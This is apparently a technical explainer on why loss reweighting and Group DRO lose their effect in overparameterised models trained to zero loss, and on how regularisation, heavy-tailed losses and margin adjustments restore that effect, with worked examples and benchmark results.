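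For example, take two inputs with three features each, $x_1=(1,0,0)$ and $x_2=(0,1,1)$, both with target 1, and start from zero. Training can only reach models of the form $a\,x_1+b\,x_2=(a,b,b)$. Such a model fits the first example if $a=1$ and the second if $2b=1$, so training must end at $(1,\,0.5,\,0.5)$. With a learning rate of 0.5, three weightings give the following models.

| Weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | Limit |
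|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | (0.944, 0.500, 0.500) | (1.000, 0.500, 0.500) | (1, 0.5, 0.5) |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | (0.997, 0.326, 0.326) | (1.000, 0.500, 0.500) | (1, 0.5, 0.5) |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | (0.401, 0.500, 0.500) | (0.994, 0.500, 0.500) | (1, 0.5, 0.5) |

After 10 steps the weights clearly matter, and after 100 they hardly do.

Many other models fit both examples, including $(1,1,0)$, which ignores the third feature. Suppose the second feature describes the bird and the third describes the background. For a new example with the same bird and the opposite background, $(0,1,-1)$, the model $(1,1,0)$ would correctly predict 1. The model that training finds predicts 0. If the targets for the two bird types are 1 and −1, this is halfway between them. No positive weighting of the two examples can fix this, but training from a different starting point, $(0,1,0)$, ends at $(1,1,0)$.

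This reasoning depends on the training loss reaching zero. Zhai and colleagues proved that it does if each example's weight settles at a positive value and the learning rate is small enough. ERM, fixed upweighting (weights in inverse proportion to group size) and Group DRO all led to the same parameters in their experiment on six handwritten digits, as predicted.

### Very wide networks

A network's output is not linear in its parameters, but in very wide networks each parameter needs to move only a little for the network to fit the data. Over such a small distance, the network behaves almost like its linear approximation around the starting point,

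$$f_{\text{lin}}(x)=f^{(0)}(x)+\big(\theta-\theta^{(0)}\big)\cdot\nabla_\theta f^{(0)}(x).$$

This is a linear model again, with the gradient $\nabla_\theta f^{(0)}(x)$ in place of the input, so the span argument applies if the gradients at the training examples are linearly independent.

It is difficult to show that the network stays close to the approximation throughout training while the example weights keep changing. Zhai and colleagues did this for fully connected networks with squared loss, again assuming that the example weights settle at positive values. With high probability over the random starting parameters, the outputs of the reweighted and ERM networks on a new example eventually differ by at most order $d^{-1/4}$, where $d$ is the number of units per layer. Making the network 16 times wider halves this bound.

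The proof requires a smooth activation function, which excludes the widely used ReLU because it has a kink at zero. It also requires output weights that start at zero, a condition Zhai and colleagues added to fix an error in an earlier proof. More importantly, a network in this regime hardly changes its internal features, while practical networks usually learn new ones. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not hold for networks in general.

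### Logistic loss: weights become a fixed shift in a growing margin

For two classes with labels $y=\pm1$, the cross-entropy loss is the logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, where $m=y\,(\theta\cdot x)$ is the example's margin. The margin is positive when the model classifies the example correctly. The loss shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Once a linear model classifies every training example correctly, making its parameters larger always reduces the loss further. The parameters therefore never converge, but their direction can, and the predicted labels depend only on that direction.

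Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, identified the limiting direction for unweighted training. It belongs to the max-margin classifier, the unit vector whose smallest margin on the training data is as large as possible. They showed that after $t$ steps

$$\theta^{(t)}=\hat\theta\,\ln t+\rho^{(t)},$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the shortest vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. The remainder $\rho^{(t)}$ stays bounded for almost all datasets, so the first term eventually dominates.

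Reweighting stops mattering because the loss is almost exactly $e^{-m}$ for a large margin $m$. When all the margins grow in proportion, the examples with the smallest margins soon account for nearly all of the gradient. These examples, the support vectors, determine the direction.

A weight on an example changes its term to

$$q_i\,e^{-m_i}=e^{-(m_i-\ln q_i)},$$

which has the same effect as subtracting $\ln q_i$ from the margin. In Waterbirds, upweighting gives each waterbird on land about 62 times the weight of a landbird on land, which amounts to a shift of $\ln 62\approx4.1$. That is a lot when margins are around 5 and very little when they are around 500. Because margins grow without limit and the shift stays the same, the weights have no influence on the final direction.

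*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proved this for linear models with fixed weights. It also showed that the weights affect how fast training converges, and that convergence is fastest when the weights resemble the support vectors' shares in the final solution. If no linear model can classify all the training data correctly, the weights permanently shift the solution on the part of the data that the model cannot separate.

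Zhai and colleagues analysed weights that change during training. If every weight converges to a positive value, the inputs are linearly independent and the learning rate is small, a linear model's direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier. A second theorem requires only that no weight approaches zero, but it assumes that the training loss goes to zero and that the model's direction converges.

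*Contextures* (2025), which restates the theory, concludes that reweighting cannot improve over ERM because the resulting models are too similar. That claim holds for the limits that the theorems describe, but the theorems do not rule out a difference at the point where training actually stops.

### How long is long enough?

A case with an exact solution gives an idea of the time involved. Take the examples $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, both with label $+1$, and use the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, which has the same tail as the logistic loss. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and very small steps from zero, the two parameters are

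$$\theta_1=\ln(1+0.9\,\tau),\qquad \theta_2=\ln(1+0.1\,\tau),$$

where $\tau$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. The max-margin classifier has $\theta_1=\theta_2$.

| $\tau$ | $\theta_1$ | $\theta_2$ | $\theta_2/\theta_1$ | Loss on the second example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 9.1 | 6.9 | 0.76 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.7 | 11.5 | 0.84 | 0.00001 |
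| 1,000,000,000,000 | 27.5 | 25.3 | 0.92 | 0.00000000001 |

The difference between the parameters stays at $\ln 9\approx2.2$ and matters less only because the parameters grow. The reweighting still affects the model's direction long after the training loss has become negligible. Soudry and colleagues proved more generally that the loss falls in proportion to $1/t$, while the distance from the max-margin direction falls only in proportion to $1/\ln t$.

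With 38 steps per epoch, the 300-epoch Waterbirds run had about 11,400 steps, and $\ln 11{,}400$ is 9.3. The shift of 4.1 from upweighting would be nearly half of that. The comparison is rough, since a ResNet50 is not linear and the margins also depend on the learning rate, but it suggests that the max-margin limit can be a poor description of a network even when its training error is zero. Byrd and Lipton's networks lost the effect of weights as large as 256:1 within 1,000 epochs, so something other than slow logarithmic growth may have contributed to that loss.

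In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) explain why weights have their largest effect early in training. They trained a small convolutional network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Under the ordinary loss, the network could tell the two large classes apart by step 40, but the two small ones only by step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it improved on all four classes together, by about step 70.

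The analysis replaces the network with a simple model that learns a vector for each example directly and uses squared loss. Distinctions between large classes involve more examples, so they contribute more to the gradient. If large classes have $R$ times as many examples as small ones, the model learns to distinguish the large ones about $\sqrt R$ times as fast, or roughly three times as fast for $R=10$. Suitable weights remove the delay for small classes, but the model ends up fitting the same labels with or without weights, so the difference eventually disappears. The analysis concerns rare classes instead of groups that cut across classes, and it describes only how the model fits its training data.

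### Do Group DRO's own weights meet the assumptions?

Zhai and colleagues' theorems assume that the weights converge to positive values. Group DRO's weights converge this way only if the differences between the groups' summed losses also converge.

With squared loss, a linear model normally meets the condition. In the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, each training point's error shrinks by a constant percentage per step as long as its weight is constant, so the summed losses are finite. A group's weight also cannot stay tiny, because the group's loss would stay high, the sum of its losses would keep growing, and the update would raise the weight again.

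Logistic loss is less straightforward because losses that fall like $1/t$ have an infinite sum. Consider again the examples $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, now as two groups under Group DRO with exponential loss. If the weights were constant, group $g$'s loss after many steps would be about

$$\frac{1}{\eta_\theta\,q_g\,t}.$$

The group with the smaller weight would have the larger loss, so the update would shift weight towards it. The weights therefore move very slowly towards equality and end up positive.

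A group's weight can also go to zero. If the second example is at $(2,0.5)$ instead, the max-margin direction is $(1,0)$, which gives the first example a margin of 1 and the second a margin of 2. The second example's loss falls like $1/t^2$, so its sum over training steps is finite, while the sum of the first example's loss grows without limit. The second group's weight therefore shrinks in proportion to $t^{-\eta_q/\eta_\theta}$. With $\eta_q=0.01$ and $\eta_\theta=0.1$, it halves between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000.

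This violates even the weaker assumption that no weight approaches zero. The conclusion still holds here because the second example is not a support vector and so does not affect the final direction. But two examples do not prove that the max-margin limit holds for Group DRO on every separable dataset, and Zhai and colleagues' theorems leave that question open.

### Where the benchmark networks fall outside the theorems

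None of Zhai and colleagues' theorems on unregularised training covers a deep network with cross-entropy loss, which all three benchmarks use. Zhai and colleagues explain that their method cannot be extended to this case because the parameters grow without limit under logistic loss, so the network moves arbitrarily far from its starting point and the linear approximation breaks down.

Xu and colleagues studied fixed weights in networks where multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant, such as ReLU networks without bias terms. They showed that, whatever the weights, the parameters still grow without limit as the penalty shrinks towards zero, so the examples with the smallest margins again come to dominate. Wang (2026), in *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules*, studied networks with one hidden layer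 that are trained to choose between two treatments, with each patient weighted by the observed outcome. Positive weights leave the limiting max-margin problem unchanged, but they may affect the path of training and which of several solutions it reaches. A deep network has many possible solutions, so the weights could have a lasting effect on which one training reaches.

Soudry and colleagues' result applies only to gradient descent, and they note that adaptive methods such as Adam have a different implicit bias. The result therefore doesn't cover Sagawa and colleagues' BERT experiments, which used a variant of Adam. However, Byrd and Lipton saw the effect of the weights fade with Adam too.

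The 16.9-point gain on Waterbirds has several possible explanations, but none is established. Training may have been too short for the effect of the weights to fade, or batch normalisation may have preserved that effect, as in Byrd and Lipton's residual networks. Neither explains why the same architecture showed no gain on CelebA. The CelebA run had more steps, about 63,600, but its learning rate was ten times lower, so it is not clear which run was effectively longer. A near-perfect fit seems to remove Group DRO's direct incentive to improve the worst group and often, but not always, most of its benefit.

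### Why small groups do badly in the common limit

All weightings lead to the same model, and that model often serves some groups badly. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) explain why in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They compare two ways of fitting all the training data. A network can rely on the spurious feature, such as the background, and memorise the minority examples for which that feature gives the wrong answer. Or it can rely on the core feature, such as the bird itself, and memorise every example in which that feature is too noisy to give a clear answer. The amount of memorisation grows with the size of the minority in the first case and with the size of the whole dataset in the second.

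To make this precise, they used a linear model whose input has three parts. The core feature is the label $y=\pm1$ plus random noise. The spurious feature is the attribute $a=\pm1$ plus less noise, and $a$ equals $y$ in the majority groups. The third part is a large number of pure noise features. With enough of them, the noise vectors of any two examples are nearly at right angles, so the model can memorise a training example by using its noise vector to correct the output on that example alone. This doesn't help on new examples, because their noise is different.

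Memorising examples lengthens the parameter vector. If each noise vector has squared length $s$, raising one example's margin by $g$ adds $g^2/s$ to the squared length of the parameters. The max-margin classifier points in the same direction as the shortest vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1, so it favours whichever solution needs less total correction to the margins.

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, 50 of them in the minority groups. For simplicity, let the spurious feature have no noise and the core feature have noise with standard deviation 1.

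- With a weight of 1 on the spurious feature, all 950 majority examples have a margin of exactly 1. The 50 minority examples have a margin of $-1$, and each needs a correction of 2. The total cost is $50\times2^2/s=200/s$.
- With only the core feature, the best weight is about 0.67. Roughly 69% of all examples then have a margin below 1 and need some correction, and the total cost is about $462/s$.

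The spurious solution is much cheaper, although it will misclassify every new minority example. With 200 minority examples it would cost $800/s$, and the core solution would be cheaper. (These figures leave out the small cost of the weight on the feature itself, and the actual max-margin classifier can combine both features.)

Upweighting the minority doesn't change this comparison, because it only increases the loss from errors on minority examples, and neither solution makes any training errors. How hard the examples are to memorise depends on how many there are, not on their weights in the loss. Removing majority examples does change the comparison, which is why subsampling can work where upweighting fails.

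Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues prove a version of this for the max-margin classifier, including solutions that mix the two features. Their Theorem 1 shows that, with enough noise features, the overparameterised model's worst-group error is at least 2/3 with high probability, which is worse than the 1/2 expected from random guessing. A model without noise features, which cannot memorise anything, has a worst-group error below 1/4 when trained with upweighting on a very large dataset.

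The theorem's conditions are extreme. The minority can make up at most one example in 2,001 but must have at least 100 examples, so the dataset needs at least 200,100. In Waterbirds, by comparison, 5% of the training images are in minority groups. The spurious feature must also be far less noisy than the core feature. The theorem shows that the mechanism can cause very high error, but not how large the effect will be on a benchmark.

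### Larger models, worse worst-group error

The same paper tested the explanation by varying model size. In the main size experiments, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues used fixed upweighting instead of Group DRO for simplicity, so the results apply to Group DRO only to the extent that both methods approach the same solution.

A ten-layer residual network was trained on CelebA at widths from 1 to 96. The narrowest network could not fit all the training data, and its worst-group error was 12.4% in training and 25.6% on the test set. As the width increased, the training error fell to zero and the worst-group test error rose to over 60%, while the average test error fell.

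One experiment on Waterbirds passed each image through a fixed pretrained network and trained logistic regressions on different numbers of random combinations of the resulting features. The best model used 90 combinations and had a worst-group test error of 26.6%. Among the models large enough to fit all the training data, the lowest worst-group test error was 42.4%.

The groups in the two real datasets may differ in other ways, so those datasets cannot show that the spurious feature is responsible, but a simulation can. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues generated 3,000 training examples, 90% of them in the majority groups, each with 100 noisy measurements of the label and 100 much cleaner measurements of the spurious attribute. A classifier that used the label measurements ideally would still be wrong on 16% of new examples in each group. The best upweighted model was too small to fit the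 data and had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at about 55%.

They then replaced the spurious measurements with pure noise. Larger models no longer had higher worst-group error, and the best model was overparameterised. The same happened when they instead made the minority groups as large as the majority groups. Both results fit the memorisation argument, which requires a useful shortcut and a minority small enough to memorise easily. They are also evidence against the simpler explanation that large models always overfit small groups.

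With ERM, worst-group error was high for both small and large models. Increasing model size therefore does harm mostly by removing the benefit that upweighting gives a small model. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) draws a similar conclusion for rare classes. It attributes the limited success of upweighting in overparameterised models to an implicit bias that does not depend on how the classes are weighted.

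### Overparameterisation as a hidden penalty

In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) reach a related result by directly measuring how much a model trained by ERM with squared loss relies on a spurious feature. For example, if a training photograph shows a boat on blue water, they keep the background, replace the boat with an unrelated object such as a truck, and calculate the covariance between the model's output on the edited image and the original label, "boat". If the model ignores the background, the covariance is zero.

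For ordinary linear regression with more examples than input dimensions, this covariance is zero on average, because the data contain enough information for the regression to separate the influence of the boat from that of the background. A moderate L2 penalty makes the covariance positive, because it favours small parameters, and a background that varies in only a few simple ways, such as being more or less blue, lets the model predict the label with them. A very strong penalty reduces the covariance again, but only because it shrinks all of the model's outputs.

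Bombari and Mondelli then consider a much larger model, a regression on $p$ random nonlinear features of the input, where $p$ is far greater than the number of examples $n$. They prove that even without a penalty its predictions approach those of linear regression *with* an L2 penalty of

$$\tilde\lambda=\frac{2\tilde\mu^2 d}{\mu_1^2\,n}.$$

Here $2d$ is the number of input dimensions, and $\tilde\mu^2/\mu_1^2$ measures how strongly nonlinear the features are. The large model therefore relies on the spurious feature even though training includes no explicit penalty on large parameters. In simulations with $d=400$ and $n=2{,}000$, the hyperbolic tangent, a common nonlinearity, gave a hidden penalty of about 0.05 and a clearly positive covariance. With a nearly linear function, the penalty was about 0.005 and the covariance was close to zero.

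Bombari and Mondelli also show that, given enough data, the penalty with the lowest ordinary test loss is in a range where the covariance is positive and still rising. Relying on the background lowers that loss as long as most boats in the test data are also on water, so choosing a model by its average performance can make the problem worse.

Their theory does not include reweighting, and it assumes random features that stay fixed during training, unlike those of real networks. But the unpenalised large model is linear in its trained parameters, starts from zero and fits all its data under squared loss, so Zhai and colleagues' span argument applies to it. Any weighting that brings the training loss to zero, including Group DRO's, would give exactly the same model, with the same reliance on the background.

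## Regularisation and other changes that restore the effect of the weights

Weighted and unweighted training converge to the same model only if the training loss goes to zero and the loss function is one, such as squared or logistic loss, for which the weights do not affect the limit. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues avoided the first condition by preventing their networks from fitting all the training data. Later papers still fit the training data perfectly but changed the loss function, and one of them also used separate data for the adversary.

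### How a penalty brings the weights back

Take again the two examples $x_1=(1,0,0)$ and $x_2=(0,1,1)$, both with target 1, and a linear model that starts from zero. With squared loss and no penalty, every positive weighting leads to $(1,0.5,0.5)$. Now add an L2 penalty of $\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$ to the weighted loss. The two inputs are at right angles, so the predictions at the solution have a simple form:

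$$\theta\cdot x_1=\frac{q_1}{q_1+\mu},\qquad \theta\cdot x_2=\frac{2q_2}{2q_2+\mu}.$$

| Weights on $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Predictions with $\mu=0.001$ | Predictions with $\mu=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.998 and 0.999 | 0.833 and 0.909 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.999 and 0.995 | 0.900 and 0.667 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.990 and 0.999 | 0.500 and 0.947 |

With the weak penalty, the model fits both examples almost exactly, whatever their weights, but with the strong penalty, an example with little weight keeps a large error.

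In a network trained on Waterbirds, the trade-off between the groups' losses is more direct because the groups share features. A strong penalty makes it hard for the network to memorise the minority images one by one, so most of its accuracy has to come from features that many images share. Relying on the background lowers the loss on the two majority groups and raises it on the two minority groups. The group weights determine whether this lowers the weighted average loss, and under ERM it usually does.

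A penalty does not guarantee a better model, though. In the example above, the second and third parameters stay equal for every $\mu$ and every weighting, so the model still predicts 0 for the new input $(0,1,-1)$. The weights can help only if the training data include examples that favour the right feature.

### Strong penalties and early stopping on the benchmarks

Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. They also lowered the learning rate from 0.001 on Waterbirds and 0.0001 on CelebA to 0.00001 on both, because the penalty interacts with batch normalisation and each penalty strength needed its own learning rate. These runs therefore differ from the standard runs in two settings. In separate experiments, they kept the standard settings but trained the ResNet50 for only one epoch and BERT for three. The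 table gives worst-group accuracies.

| Dataset and regularisation | ERM, training | Group DRO, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, $\lambda=1.0$ | 35.7% | 97.5% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| CelebA, $\lambda=0.1$ | 40.4% | 93.4% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Waterbirds, one epoch | 7.1% | 74.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, one epoch | 14.2% | 85.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, three epochs | 78.6% | 83.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

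Once the networks could no longer fit everything, ERM neglected the worst group in training as well as in testing. Group DRO kept that group's training accuracy high, and most of it carried over to new data. (In several of the one-epoch runs, test accuracy is higher than training accuracy, probably because the training figure averages over an epoch in which the network was still learning.)

Sagawa and colleagues describe ERM as sacrificing the worst group for average training accuracy. That fits CelebA, where the penalised ERM network had 95.7% average training accuracy and the Group DRO network had 95.0%. But on Waterbirds, Group DRO had the higher average, 99.1% against 97.6%, so a penalised network could evidently fit nearly all the training images. ERM minimises the average loss plus the penalty, and the minority images may have contributed too little to the average loss for fitting them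 to offset the penalty on larger parameters. ERM may also have been slow to learn them because the learning rate was so low.

The gap between the two test columns overstates Group DRO's advantage over well-tuned ERM. On Waterbirds the gap is 63 percentage points with the penalty and 79 with early stopping, but these settings made ERM much worse than the 60.0% it reached with standard settings. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned ERM separately, it reached 63.7% on Waterbirds, 47.8% on CelebA and 66.4% on MultiNLI. The penalised Group DRO runs lead these figures by 21 points on Waterbirds and 39 on CelebA, and the early-stopped run leads by 11 on MultiNLI. Newer ERM runs reached 73–75% on Waterbirds, which would cut the lead there to about 10 points. The lead on CelebA remains, as a 2026 ERM run still reached only 44.6%.

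How much regularisation helps Group DRO itself also differs between datasets. Compared with Group DRO's standard runs, the strong penalty raised worst-group accuracy by 8 points on Waterbirds and 46 on CelebA, and lowered average accuracy by about one point on each. Early stopping lowered average accuracy more, by about four points on Waterbirds and three on CelebA.

Stronger L2 penalties did not help BERT. Sagawa and colleagues tried seven values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 10, and worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI was similar to or worse than with no penalty. That may not hold for language models in general. *STaR-DRO* (2026) fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using a variant of Group DRO. A stronger L2 penalty lowered the validation loss in every group and narrowed the range across groups from 0.22–0.34 to 0.21–0.29. The spread fell by a third, from 0.12 to 0.08, although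 the paper describes it as roughly halved.

Training fewer parameters can also prevent a perfect fit. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies the best loss weights for last-layer retraining, which refits only the final layer of a trained network. The loss weights still have an effect because a single layer often cannot fit all the data.

### Adjusting each group's loss for its size

Even with the strong penalty, the Waterbirds network trained with Group DRO had a gap between training and test accuracy of 15.4 points in the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point in the largest. Groups with equal training losses would therefore still have unequal test losses. Ideally, training would minimise the largest value of $\hat L_g(\theta)+\delta_g$, where $\delta_g$ is the group's generalisation gap, but nobody can compute $\delta_g$ from the training data alone.

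Sagawa and colleagues replace it with a simple stand-in, $C/\sqrt{n_g}$, and minimise

$$\max_{g}\Big\{\hat L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big\}.$$

The adjustment contains a square root because the average of $n_g$ independent losses typically differs from its expected value by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, and many theoretical bounds on overfitting shrink at the same rate. The constant $C$ represents the model's capacity to overfit and has to be tuned. With $C=2$, the adjustments for Waterbirds are as follows.

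| Group | Training images | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0.27 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 0.15 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.06 |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.03 |

The adjustment is a constant, so it doesn't appear in the gradient of any group's loss. It acts only through the group weights, by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss in the exponentiated gradient update. When all four training losses are equal and $\eta_q=0.01$, the weight of waterbirds on land doubles relative to that of landbirds on land about every 300 steps. The ratio of the two weights stops changing when the training loss is 0.23 lower on waterbirds on land than on landbirds on land. For example, if the network gives the correct label a probability of 95% on waterbirds on land, it could settle at about 75% on landbirds on land. In ERM the same constants would have no effect, because they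 would only add a fixed number to the average loss.

Regularisation is still necessary. If a network fits every image, all the training losses are close to zero, so the required difference of 0.23 never appears. The weight of the smallest group then keeps growing towards 1, but it multiplies a loss that is almost zero.

With the strong penalty and $C=2$, worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5% in the 2019 experiments. Average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%, because landbirds on land have nearly three quarters of the weight in the average and the adjustment lets their loss rise. $C=4$ was too large, and the small groups did better at the expense of the large ones. On CelebA, the best adjustment raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.1 points, from 86.7% to 87.8%, a difference of two images if the worst group both times was the 180 blond men in the test set. CelebA's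 smallest group has 1,387 training images, so its adjustment at $C=2$ would be only 0.05.

The formula gives only a rough estimate of the true gaps. On Waterbirds, the smallest group's adjustment is about 8 times the largest group's, while its measured accuracy gap was 15 times as large. The two ratios need not agree, because accuracy and loss are on different scales, but a single $C$ may still not suit all groups. Sagawa and colleagues chose $C$ from the whole numbers 0 to 5 by worst-group validation accuracy, which requires enough validation examples from the rarest group.

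### How weak a penalty is too weak

Zhai and colleagues proved that a penalty has little effect on the final model if the training loss still ends up close to zero. Their Theorem 6 applies to very wide networks trained with squared loss and an L2 penalty on the distance from the starting parameters. If the training loss ends up below $\varepsilon$, then on any new example the model's output differs from that of unregularised ERM by at most order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, plus a term that vanishes as the network gets wider. Unlike their results without a penalty, this one does not require the group weights to converge.

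For a linear model, the square root follows in three steps.

1. A squared loss below $\varepsilon$ means that the errors on the training examples are at most of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$.
2. The penalty only pulls the parameters back towards their starting point, so their total movement still stays in the span of the inputs, where only one model fits the data exactly.
3. Within that span, the training outputs determine the parameters through a linear formula. Errors of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ in the outputs therefore put the parameters within order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the exact fit, which is the ERM solution.

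The hidden constant can be large if some training inputs are nearly combinations of others. A training loss of 0.0001 therefore does not guarantee that the outputs agree to within 0.01.

Zhai and colleagues compared penalties of $\mu=0.1$ and $\mu=10$ on the same six handwritten digits as before. With $\mu=0.1$, the training loss still went to almost zero, and ERM, fixed upweighting and Group DRO all reached practically the same parameters. With $\mu=10$, the loss stayed clearly above zero and the three models differed.

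For logistic loss the guarantee is looser. Theorem 9 compares a regularised wide network with the max-margin classifier of its linear approximation, and does require the weights to settle at positive values. If the training loss ends below $\varepsilon$, the two give the same label wherever the absolute value of the max-margin classifier's output exceeds a constant times $1/\sqrt{-\ln 2\varepsilon}$. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers this threshold by only about a third, so the weights can still change predictions near the decision boundary even when the remaining loss is small.

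Zhai and colleagues conclude that regularisation makes a difference only if it significantly lowers training performance. The relevant measure is the loss, because a penalty strong enough to matter can leave training accuracy high. The penalised Group DRO network on Waterbirds still classified 99.1% of its training images correctly, but an image counts as correct even if the network gives its label a probability of only 70%, which is a loss of 0.36.

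These theorems describe what happens after unlimited training, so they do not cover early stopping, which Zhai and colleagues list as a limitation. However, for a linear model with squared loss, the three-step argument holds at any moment during training, because the parameters never leave the span. A run that stops once its loss has fallen to $\varepsilon$ is within order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the common solution. Early stopping can therefore preserve a large effect of the weights only if the training loss is still substantial when training stops. The one-epoch runs seem to have met this condition, since their worst-group training accuracies under Group DRO were 74.2% and 85.1%. Zhai and colleagues regard the benchmarks on which early stopping works as easy, and cite other studies in which reweighting did not significantly beat ERM on real applications even with early stopping.

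### Losses with a heavier tail

Some researchers wanted to keep the perfect fit and make the weights count anyway. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, trace the problem to the exponential tail of the logistic loss, which turns a weight into a fixed shift of the margin. They replace the tail with one that falls like a power of the margin $m$. A weight of $w$ then rescales the margin:

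$$\frac{w}{m^{\alpha}}=\frac{1}{\big(w^{-1/\alpha}\,m\big)^{\alpha}}.$$

Halving a margin changes the loss by the same factor whether the margin is 500 or 5, so the effect of the weight does not fade as margins grow. In the experiments, the loss is a rescaled logistic loss for margins below 1 and a power of the margin above 1.

For a linear model that can classify all the training data correctly, they prove that gradient descent converges to the direction

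$$\hat\theta_\alpha=\arg\min_{\lVert\theta\rVert_2=1}\ \sum_{i=1}^n\frac{w_i}{\big(y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i\big)^{\alpha}},$$

where the minimum is over models that classify every training example correctly. The weights appear explicitly in this formula. For the examples $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, both with label $+1$, each parameter of the solution is proportional to $w_i^{1/(\alpha+2)}$. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and $\alpha=1$, the second parameter is 0.48 times the first however long training goes on, whereas under the exponential loss this ratio creeps up towards 1.

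At $\alpha=1$ the solution depends on the weights only through their cube roots, which weakens their influence. Wang and colleagues show the effect for two classes, with $\tau$ majority examples for every minority example and many more input dimensions than examples. Noise then makes the examples nearly perpendicular to each other, and each contributes to the model roughly in proportion to the cube root of its weight. For the minority's total contribution to match the majority's, the minority weight $w$ has to satisfy $w^{1/3} = \tau$, so it should be about $\tau^3$ instead of the usual $\tau$. With 62 majority examples per minority example, that would be about 240,000.

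With such weights, their bound on the test error goes to zero as the dataset and the dimension grow together, provided the class centres are far enough apart. When the imbalance is severe, the max-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 on a balanced test set, and the proof gives at least 1/4 on the minority class. These results are for data with rare classes and no spurious feature.

In 2021 experiments, Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on 2% of CelebA, which left 33 blond men, until it fitted every training example. They ran each setting ten times and tested on 180 images from each group. With the usual inverse-group-size weights squared, average test accuracy was 78.7% for cross-entropy and 82.7% for the heavy-tailed loss. Cross-entropy with the usual weights and early stopping did better, at 84.9%. With squared weights and early stopping, cross-entropy scored 85.1% and the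 heavy-tailed loss 85.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The heavy-tailed loss was thus most useful on CelebA when the network was trained to a perfect fit.

They also combined both losses with Group DRO, again without early stopping or strong penalties. Worst-group accuracy was 60.4% for cross-entropy and 66.5% for the heavy-tailed loss, a difference of about two standard errors. Plain cross-entropy without Group DRO reached only 43.1%. Group DRO therefore raised the accuracy of cross-entropy by 17 points even though the network fitted all its training data, on a small version of the dataset where Sagawa and colleagues had found no gain. Discarding images until the groups were equal in size gave 72.1%, with a standard error of 8.6 points.

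### Giving small groups larger margins

A more direct approach is to choose the margins themselves. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, analyse a loss with three settings for each group,

$$\omega_g\,\ln\!\big(1+e^{\iota_g-\Delta_g m}\big),$$

where $\omega_g$ is an ordinary weight, $\iota_g$ is added to the exponent, and $\Delta_g$ multiplies the margin. They call it the vector-scaling (VS) loss. For large margins, $\omega_g$ and $\iota_g$ both act as fixed shifts and fade in the same way. Only $\Delta_g$ changes the limit. For a separable linear problem, the solution approaches the direction of the shortest vector that gives every example in group $g$ a margin of at least $1/\Delta_g$.

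Suppose the examples $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are two groups, with $\Delta_1=1$ and $\Delta_2=0.5$. The second example must have a margin of 2 when the first has a margin of 1, so the limiting direction is $(1,2)$ instead of $(1,1)$. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* explains this by showing that multiplying an example's output by $\Delta$ is the same as multiplying its input by $\Delta$. Ordinary training on the shrunken inputs needs larger parameters to reach the same margin, and those parameters produce a larger margin on inputs of the original size.

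A small group needs a small $\Delta_g$ to get a large margin in the end, but $\Delta_g$ also multiplies the gradient. At the start of training, when all outputs are near zero, it works exactly like an ordinary weight, so the small group is underweighted just when weights have the most influence. A suitable $\iota_g$ can compensate early on, and its effect then fades. In Kini and colleagues' experiments on imbalanced image classes, adding $\iota_g$ raised training accuracy after 200 epochs from about 93% to about 97%, but after 300 epochs balanced accuracy was nearly the same with and without it.

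On Waterbirds, $\Delta_g$ was the ratio of the group's size to the largest group's size, raised to the power 0.3. With this setting, the target margin for waterbirds on land is about 3.5 times that for landbirds on land. A ResNet50 was trained for 300 epochs, and the last epoch's worst-group accuracy was averaged over ten runs.

| Loss | Without Group DRO | With Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 68.1% | 75.2% |
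| Additive setting only | 70.1% | 74.3% |
| Multiplicative setting only | 75.4% | 79.9% |
| Both settings | 76.7% | 78.9% |

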